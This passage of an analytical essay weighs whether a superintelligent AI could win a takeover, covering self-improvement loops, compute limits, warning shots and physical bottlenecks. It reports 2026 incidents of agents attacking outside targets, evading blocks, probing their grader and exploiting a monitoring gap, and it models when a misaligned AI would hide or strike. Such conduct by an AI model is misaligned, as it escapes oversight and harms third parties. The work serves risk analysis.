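The estimates of *r* range from well below 1 to well above it, so they do not settle whether the gap would open in months or years. They also use the number of paper authors as a measure of research effort, which ignores any change in how good the researchers were. Yet even in the slowest row of the table, capacity would grow about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson consider that roughly comparable to the present pace, but the growth would start from AI that could already replace AI researchers.

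### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI research is largely experimental, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers with ideas to test would still be competing for the same computers. Epoch AI made this objection precise with a standard formula from economics, which Davidson reconstructed in a follow-up post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* If K is computing power, L is the amount of research thinking and Y is the speed of progress, then in its simplest form

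Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative and K is set to 1, progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed, however many or however clever the researchers are. Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, which limits progress to about six times today's speed. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and at zero there is no limit.

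Davidson finds it implausible that progress could speed up by at most a factor of six. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. If they were right and the ceiling were six, that modest improvement in staff would already give all the speed-up that unlimited superintelligences could. He adds that the economic studies usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while the loop would involve changes of many thousands. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more experiments over time.

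A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative, and that fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's computing power over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments has already fallen greatly. Algorithmic progress did not slow as a result.

One reader of the post objected to the formula itself by imagining a world with today's chips and a single AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary one. In that world, the formula implies that billions of superintelligences could make Bob's work only a few times faster, yet the real industry already moves far faster than Bob could. The formula's limit on the speedup depends on the assumption that thinking and computing power are in balance today, and nobody has shown that they are.

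Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. If so, a shortage of chips would hardly slow progress early on but could do so after a few factors of ten of growth. He estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, though he described this figure as very tentative.

Training the largest models also takes months of continuous computing, and each new generation might have to wait for a run to finish. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they would fit into eight. The runs would still add delay, and shortening them would leave less of each gain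 for making the systems more capable.

There is little direct evidence on the bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and reports that one attempt to measure how well researchers can replace computing power in AI research was inconclusive. Another study found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. That could mean that better algorithms help only when developers also have more chips. Alternatively, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, researchers concentrated on large-scale methods because they expected to keep getting more chips. If so, automated researchers with fixed hardware might find improvements that humans had no reason to look for.

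### What the measurements show so far

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's figures for September 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That rise is fast but fairly steady, as a gradualist would expect. However, progress could also look steady just before a feedback loop becomes strong enough to matter.

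METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the length of tasks instead. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about three and a half hours, though a later correction lowered recent figures by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, because METR's tasks cannot measure longer horizons reliably. The trend supports Carlsmith's suggestion to Soares that AI might manage short tasks well before long ones, rather than learning to do everything at once, but METR could miss a sudden jump at longer horizons, where detecting one would be most useful.

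AI companies also publish measures of how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both that paper and *RSI Is the New AGI* report that Claude wrote 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview release of its coding tool. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because an engineer can now produce many lines that add little.

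A comparison of research decisions is more informative. Claude models released in 2025 made better choices than human researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally. That shows how much the company values the help, but not how much it speeds up the research.

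By Soares's standard, these figures suggest that the endgame has begun. Whether it will be short depends on how strong the feedback is, and Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate this. They follow one trip around the loop, which depends on three quantities:

1. How much algorithms improve for each increase in research effort. The paper takes this to be one for one, because both have roughly tripled each year.
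2. How much capability improves when algorithms do. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 points to the Epoch index.
3. How much research effort increases for each point on the index. Almost no direct evidence exists for this one.

If one extra point raises research effort by 15 per cent, algorithms become about 15 per cent more efficient. That adds about one more point (0.15 × 6.5 ≈ 1), so the loop can continue with no extra people or chips. If the increase in research effort is smaller, each round adds less than the one before and the acceleration dies out.

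Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the gain started from zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold over the same interval would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR surveyed technical workers and found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

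The conclusion is less secure than those numbers make it look. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The first quantity is also uncertain. One estimate in the paper is that algorithms across the whole development process improve tenfold a year, instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below 9. But if research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold, as OpenAI's figure suggests, the threshold would be higher than 15.

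The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, but the effect of the next point is what matters. Cunningham and colleagues expect that effect to be growing. In a note for METR (July 2026), two of them wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". In 2025, before most of this evidence existed, a METR pilot study asked forecasters whether the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029. Experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent and superforecasters 8 per cent.

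### Would one AI pull ahead of the others?

These figures describe how fast AI is improving, or might improve, but a decisive strategic advantage depends on how far one AI is ahead of everyone else. Suppose the leading company's best system gains 14 points a year and a rival is three months behind. The gap is 3.5 points. If both companies then progress ten times faster and the rival is still three months behind, the gap becomes 35 points, equal to two and a half years of progress at the present rate. This can happen without either company making a secret breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that small differences in technical skill between AI companies could turn into large differences in power.

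The leader's gap over its rivals closes again when the leader hits a limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe several ways a period of fast progress could turn out to be a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty 2026) addresses the common complaint that AI research agents pick only low-hanging fruit, comparing such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the complaint is right, the leader's automated researchers would soon run out of easy improvements, and its rivals could catch up by finding the same ones.

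Progress may also be uneven across skills. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. They expect progress to speed up first in fields where answers are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics, and to be much slower in messier ones. So far, the wider economy shows little sign of the speed visible inside AI companies. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

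Soares told Carlsmith that they might disagree about this. Soares distinguishes narrow from general ability, and expects general ability to "hit the Earth like a hammer". A system with only narrow superhuman skills would fall short of superintelligence, so the claim that a superintelligence would almost certainly win would not apply to it. It could still be very dangerous. Hacking may be among the first skills to advance rapidly, because it is easy to check whether an attempt worked. Persuading officials or managing a secret organisation gives much slower and noisier feedback.

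Rival AIs might hold back a decisively superhuman AI. Carlsmith asked Soares whether he was imagining a single AI that could defeat everyone fairly easily, even while other companies and countries were scaling up their own AIs and trying to defend themselves. Soares replied that the case for a decisive advantage from thinking alone seemed "pretty open-and-shut" to him. But an AI can be vastly better than any human and only slightly better than its rivals. For example, the chess engine Stockfish would beat any living person, but another engine, Leela, held it to a draw.

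Rival AIs can protect people only if some of them are on people's side. If one company's training methods produce a misaligned system, similar methods elsewhere may do the same, and several misaligned AIs might prefer making a deal with each other to fighting on behalf of humans. The rivals must also be in use when they are needed. A company whose research is accelerating may keep its newest system to itself, in which case the public and most governments would be defending themselves with an older one. Even then, the leading AI's advantage has to last long enough for it to carry out its plan, and a three-month lead is of little use if the plan takes three years.

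## The reply that people would notice and respond

An AI with only a modest lead would have to carry out its plan while people were trying to stop it. Critics who make this reply expect a warning shot first, meaning a serious but survivable AI failure that prompts people to act. Governments and companies could then restrict AI systems, shut them down or build defences against them. These measures would not have to be perfect, because an AI without a vast lead might need secrecy, money, computers and human helpers all at once, and losing one of them could defeat it.

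Carlsmith made a version of this reply in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He thought it misleading to picture a big red button that releases an AI into the world once and for all. He thought developers would more likely use their systems in limited settings first, learn what went wrong, and withdraw the systems' powers when they saw problems. He also expected long delays between building a system and relying on it. For example, a military would not give the first advanced AI it obtained control of all its nuclear weapons.

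Soares expected something closer to *Catch-22*, Joseph Heller's novel about the absurdity of war, with everyone fumbling. In one of his examples, a company releases a clearly unsafe AI because a government already has a copy and will probably use it even more recklessly the following week.

### Would people act on a warning?

Soares thinks people would waste a warning shot, and his evidence is COVID-19, which he calls a $10 trillion warning shot about biological risks. He bet that the world would neither permanently ban gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, nor maintain the means to develop and distribute vaccines quickly. He says that only a handful of academics defend gain-of-function research and that its benefits are dubious. He expects AI to be much harder to stop, because it has visible benefits and enormous businesses behind it.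 He also predicted that people would excuse an AI failure by saying the system made the mistake only because it was too stupid.

Carlsmith found the example of gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but he countered it with the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, which provoked strong reactions despite being far smaller disasters than the pandemic. He added that some kinds of incompetence could help, such as people's distrust of unfamiliar technology like cloning and their strong reactions to small incidents like accidents with self-driving cars.

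A country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas or coal instead, but an AI company that stops training new models falls behind its rivals. After nuclear accidents, some countries abandoned reactors while others kept building them. A similarly uneven reaction to AI would protect people if only a few leading companies could build a dangerous system and all of them stopped, but it would do much less if many developers were close behind.

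Carlsmith then described a much larger warning, in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills only 50 million people. Governments regain control by turning off the entire internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He expected this to lead to a worldwide backlash, bans on research, and countries threatening to bomb any nation that built a large enough computing cluster. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but thought it very unlikely that an AI would have just the right level of ability to cause it. Their disagreement is mainly about how likely such a disaster is.

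They also disagreed about warnings that involve no damage. Soares imagined developers discovering that their AI is drawing up plans to kill everyone, then retraining it until it seems to stop. He thinks the AI would still make such plans, but the developers' tests would no longer detect them. Carlsmith expected much more alarm if the head of an AI company saw a plan that openly described killing everyone, though he was less sure about subtler signs. If Soares is right, retraining the AI would be worse than not responding, because it would be just as dangerous as before and the developers would have lost the evidence.

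### How long would AI stay in the narrow band?

Soares suspects that few AIs could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If he is right, warning shots on that scale will be rare. He was willing to raise the figure to $10 trillion, since a trillion dollars of damage "is not all that huge a number these days".

The chance of a warning depends on how long AI systems remain in the band. Suppose the most capable systems cause a disaster of this size once a year on average while they are in it. If they cross the band in a weekend, as Soares thinks possible, the chance of a warning shot is about 0.5 per cent. If they take six months, it is 39 per cent, and if they take two years, 86 per cent. Someone who expects slow progress will therefore expect warnings that Soares does not, even if the two agree about how people would react.

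How long AI stays in the band also depends on whether dangerous skills arrive together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers (Amodei 2026). (An agent is an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running software or using websites.) He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His estimate is a worry rather than a measurement, and it falls short of a trillion dollars. But a swarm that was excellent at hacking and no better than today's systems at biology or manufacturing could do enormous damage without any obvious way to kill everyone. AI would remain in the band until those other skills caught up, which might not take long if AI systems were by then doing most AI research.

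### Why an AI might hide, and why it might act too soon

A strategic AI might give no warning. Soares expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions until people can no longer stop it. If it did, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence of safety, because a misaligned AI would behave like a well-aligned one while people were still in control.

The risk of replacement pushes the other way, and a simple formula shows how strongly. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at 0. Let *p* be its chance of success today, *q* its chance if it waits, and *r* the probability that its developers replace it first. It does better to act today if

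p > (1 − r) × q

Suppose that waiting would raise the AI's chance of success to 95 per cent. If the risk of replacement is 10 per cent, its overall chance of success from waiting is about 86 per cent, so it should wait unless its chance of winning now is higher than that. If the risk of replacement is 90 per cent, the overall chance from waiting falls to 9.5 per cent, and an AI with a one-in-ten chance of winning now should act at once. It would fail nine times out of ten, and each failure that people survived would be a warning shot.

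So developers who replace their models often could cause some misaligned AIs to reveal themselves while they are still weak. This is a risky safety plan, since it accepts a one-in-ten chance of losing control each time. An AI might also accept being replaced if it expected its successor to have similar goals. And the calculation assumes the AI knows when its developers plan to replace it and cares about what happens afterwards, which is not true of every misaligned system.

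### The incidents of 2026

The first public evidence about warning shots involving AI agents came in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. According to Amodei, they attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

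The table shows how later cases came to light. The dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* and Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking ability | May | Google disclosed it on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked |
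| An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | OpenAI found it in August and emailed the government on 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI said about a week later that its agents were responsible |
| OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites | Summer | OpenAI disclosed it on 25 September |

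Hugging Face noticed its intruder quickly, but Australia did not. The agent's task was to find information about public spending on medicine, and it got around repeated blocks to reach files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. OpenAI emailed Australian officials 84 days after the first access, and at least 44 of those days passed before it knew what had happened. The company then waited at least 10 more, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The email went to a public mailbox that officials checked once a day and that often received hoaxes. The agency that runs the portal took another five days to tell Australia's cyber security centre.

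Reviews of old records uncovered some of these cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The commentator thezvi points out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what was in effect a shared message board during months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face.

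Both sides can claim some support from this record. The agents caused trouble early, when it did little harm, rather than hiding until they were strong enough to win. People found out, as Carlsmith would expect. But the companies responsible were often slow to find out, and in Australia nobody stopped the agent while it was active. A system trying to prepare an attack could have done a lot in 44 days.

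### What companies and governments did about it

Soares predicted that even a major warning shot probably wouldn't "make a dent in the institutional inertia" behind AI research. The 2026 incidents were tiny compared with the trillion-dollar failures he was discussing, yet companies did slow down:

- OpenAI halted development of some models after the attack on Hugging Face, and paused training of its most capable models again in September.
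- Anthropic temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported.
- OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.
- On 30 November Anthropic postponed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

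Anthropic's delay is the most surprising of these for someone who shares Soares's pessimism. Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that he also introduced a 14-day wait before Anthropic can use a new frontier model to improve its successors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work. If companies do this after incidents that caused little damage, it is hard to believe they would do nothing after a disaster.

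The measures were small, though. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Even a six-week delay sets progress back by less than two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent rate of 14 points a year, and Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its delay.

OpenAI mostly used its pause to repair its containment. It had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and cut off internet access. These repairs make it harder for an agent to escape, but they do not change what it would do if it did. Anthropic's delay was meant to improve alignment as well as security.

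Governments did less than the companies. Australia set up a taskforce to review how the country handles such incidents and whether anyone had broken the law. The taskforce's findings will inform new legislation. The United States agreed with China to share information on AI dangers, but President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

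Amodei himself does not think voluntary steps are enough. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed laws that would require testing and limit how fast AI could improve itself. He also wrote that halting AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might get ahead. thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even the safety standard Anthropic wants other companies to copy is "woefully inadequate".

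Responses like these could matter even if Soares is right that nobody could beat a superintelligence, because people might prevent anyone from building one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, proposes limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. If such limits held, the AI that the decisive-capability argument describes would not exist. OpenAI did not say what the first limit should be, and complained that it often has to make important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

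### Defences that only have to work partly

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued that people could survive an attack by a much stronger AI if they had prepared for one. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the version of the scenario where everyone dies, an AI secretly infects almost the whole population with biological weapons in 2030, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

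Buterin mainly objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest could install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

He estimates roughly that better air could cut disease transmission fourfold, telling people within hours that they were infected could cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune system could cut it by another factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A disease that would spread from each patient to 15 others, about as contagious as measles, would then spread to fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. Sensors that recognised unfamiliar viruses would also make a silent worldwide infection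 much harder. These figures are guesses, and they assume that the measures' effects multiply and that most of the world adopts them. Buterin accepts that the measures would not protect against tiny killer drones or mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

Buterin thinks a high probability that the attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already held a powerful position, though he does not claim that people would win cleanly. In terms of the earlier formula, an AI that already had 80 per cent of what it wanted should not risk losing it on an attack with a 60 per cent chance of success. Such a risk would not deter an AI that expected people to replace it next week.

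Buterin's defences work only if the leading AI does not control everyone's police and physical security, cannot disable the defences by hacking, and has not persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. He is optimistic about preventing hacking in the long run because, if everyone has strong tools for finding bugs, developers can find flaws in their software before releasing it. But he accepts that in the short term, an attacker who alone had a superintelligent bug finder would find plenty of flaws. To counter persuasion, he wants people to have their own AI systems that are loyal to them, starting with politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions.

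Too little warning would undermine most of these plans. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes ten crisis exercises with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists. The participants had to respond to a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while several countries and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. They named better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build. Their advice also depended on how they judged the situation, such as whether AI had transformed the threat or only made it somewhat worse, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Officials who disagreed about those questions in a real emergency could lose time. The exercises dealt with human misuse and an accident, so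 they do not show how officials would cope with an AI that was working against them.

The most serious problem with Buterin's plan is that AI systems would have to design and run most of the defences. If all the best ones were misaligned and cooperating, they could supply defences with hidden faults or withhold them altogether. The plan needs the second-strongest AI to be on people's side and not too far behind. Buterin himself writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody keeps up. In an interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described the worst case as a sudden leap, perhaps in nanotechnology or algorithms, that lets whoever finds it make all the other discoveries first and take over everything. So his plan is a reply to people who think a slightly superhuman AI would easily win, but not to Soares, who is talking about an AI with a lead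 that Buterin agrees would defeat his defences.

### Would the lessons of 2026 apply to a much stronger AI?

Amodei thinks pausing AI development in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones that existed then. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes today's models are different, and they are certainly more informative. But the gap between them and a vastly superhuman AI could be as large as the one he describes.

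The only 2026 incidents we know about are also the ones that people found. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. OpenAI's own tests found no trivial way for agents to reach the internet while hiding what they were doing. That is reassuring about the agents it tested, but the company also says that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

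People's failures in 2026 are better evidence than their successes of how they would respond to a superintelligence. If a warning about a clumsy agent took 84 days to reach the Australian government, a warning about a careful one would probably take longer, unless officials and companies had improved. Hugging Face's quick detection is very weak evidence that anyone would detect an AI that understood the company's security better than its own engineers did.

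The chance that people notice in time depends on how well the AI hides and how long its plan takes. Suppose people notice an AI's secret activity after 60 days on average, with the same chance of noticing it each day. A plan that takes a week would stay hidden 89 per cent of the time, but a plan that takes a year would stay hidden only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If a more capable AI took ten times as long to detect, the year-long plan would stay hidden 54 per cent of the time, and if it took a hundred times as long, 94 per cent. Ordinary vigilance would therefore be a strong defence against a moderately capable AI with a slow plan, but a weak one against an AI that hid very well or could finish in a week.

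## The reply that physical work takes time

An AI that can plan a takeover in minutes may still need months or years to carry it out, because experiments, factory construction and the work of the people it hires all take time. Critics argue that people would therefore have a period in which they could find and stop even a superintelligence. This reply allows that the AI might be vastly superhuman when it acts, so it directly challenges the claim that such an AI would almost certainly win.

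### Why faster thinking has a limited effect

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of the reply. On their book's website, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they describe a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours spent riding a horse to the shop and back and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

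Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. Suppose a fraction *f* of a project's time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f), however large *s* is. The table applies the formula to a project that would take people ten years.

| Share of the ten years spent thinking | Duration if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Duration if thinking is instant |
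|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1 year |
| 99% | 40 days | 37 days |

Once thinking is very fast, making it faster hardly helps. Moderna, for example, settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome becoming public, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Designing it instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months, because testing and manufacturing took nearly all the rest.

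### What extra intelligence cannot replace

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* borrows an idea from economics to think about these limits. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. He suggests asking, in the same way, how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. Sometimes it helps little, because cells grow at a fixed speed or nobody has the data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories, but they need a bigger accelerator to choose between them. His list of limits also includes inherently unpredictable systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

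Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and rarely go right the first time.

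Amodei's reasons for expecting even a tenfold gain support Soares's premise that thinking is the bottleneck. He points out that a small number of researchers make many of the most important discoveries in biology, often the same people each time, which suggests that the discoveries depend on skill rather than luck or money. Scientists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A smarter reader of the same papers might have realised this much sooner.

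Yudkowsky and Soares expect much faster progress. Their "best wild guess", quoted in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, is that a superintelligence would take less than a week to learn to design genomes for custom life forms. The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because Amodei's covers finished medicines and assumes an AI weaker than a superintelligence, while theirs covers only the understanding needed to design something.

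However, Amodei doubts that a smarter AI would achieve much more, because factors other than intelligence would still hold it back. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader of the essay asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. Amodei partly agrees, since he expects intelligence to overcome many of them over time, but this doesn't settle whether that would take weeks or decades.

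Amodei's estimate also assumes an AI that obeys the law and avoids harming people. He notes that an unaligned AI might do neither. It could skip clinical trials, steal data and ignore building permits. But it might have to work in secret, without the public money, willing volunteers and open access to laboratories that medical researchers have.

Amodei does not think physical limits are a reason to relax. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the same level of AI raises "civilizational concerns" for him. A tenfold speed-up in research would be a huge advantage to anyone developing weapons, even if the results took years to arrive.

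The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on human institutions. Under their theory, *AI as Normal Technology*, AI will affect society slowly even if its abilities improve quickly. They argue that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a talk on the theory, Narayanan described speed limits at each stage from a new capability to a useful product, then to early users, and finally to changes in how organisations work. He expected the effects to unfold over decades. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day.

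These delays affect people who are deciding whether to use AI. An AI that steals money and rents computers under a false name doesn't need hospitals to change their procedures. The theory is more relevant to an AI that hopes to gain power peacefully, because it can't run a factory until somebody connects it to one. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the limits *should* be external to AI systems, so the theory is partly a recommendation. Companies that give AI control of factories and laboratories remove some of those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

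### How far ahead any mind can see

A superintelligence could save a lot of time if it could predict the results of its actions accurately enough to get everything right the first time. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that for some systems no mind could do this. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially, so predictions soon become unreliable. For example, detailed weather simulations are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than the historical average for that place and time of year.

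More precise measurement does little to extend predictions of a pinball's path. AI Impacts calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk on the table. If the uncertainty starts at the width of an atom, it grows to the width of a disk after 12 bounces (5¹² is about 244 million). Measuring the ball's position 1,000 times more precisely would make only about four more bounces predictable.

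AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses this to reject one kind of takeover story, in which an AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events that ends with the AI's factories killing everyone. The chain would pass through a chaotic system at some point, so the AI could not know what would happen next. The same research suggests that people might be harder to manipulate than some fear, because parts of the brain behave chaotically. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain might stop matching the original within a second. But Heninger and Johnson say nobody knows how far this makes human behaviour unpredictable.

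An AI also doesn't need to predict what any particular person will do. Suppose it sends a fraudulent message to 500 employees, and each has a 1 per cent chance of falling for it. It can't predict who will, but there is a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one of them does. In many takeover plans, the AI could similarly try many people and use whoever responds.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. They think such teams, with simple computer tools, are already close to the best anyone could do with the available information. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose AI 2027 scenario Buterin criticised, replied that there is no reason to think evolution made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human intelligence is special because of people's mastery of their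 tools, not their biology. Even if they are right, the limit depends on what information the forecaster has. An AI that had broken into a government's email could forecast the government's decisions much better than a team working from the news.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an online reply to the AI Impacts research, objects that the argument from chaos would apply equally to humans, who live in the same unpredictable world yet make plans that work and have come to dominate other animals. The essay adds that people can often control a chaotic system without predicting it. For example, a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough holds it upright. A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* similarly argued that the unpredictability of a ball bouncing by itself does not show how well somebody could play.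 A good player can trap the ball on a flipper and aim again, which removes most of the uncertainty built up since the last shot.

AI Impacts accepts some of this. It says that people could partly control the weather, but only by adjusting what they do every day as new uncertainties arise. It also doubts the suggestion, which it attributes to Barak and Edelman, that people with specialised AI tools could match a superintelligence. So chaos does not show that a takeover is impossible, but it does mean that the AI could not work out the whole plan in advance. It would have to keep watching what happened and adjusting the plan, which takes time and gives people more opportunities to notice.

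### Can more thought replace experiments?

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part of a project takes as long as before. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption. They argue that a superintelligence would find ways to shorten the slow part, just as a shopper who hates queues might write a better list or have the groceries delivered. If the physical work becomes *w* times shorter, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

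1 / ((1 − f)/w + f/s)

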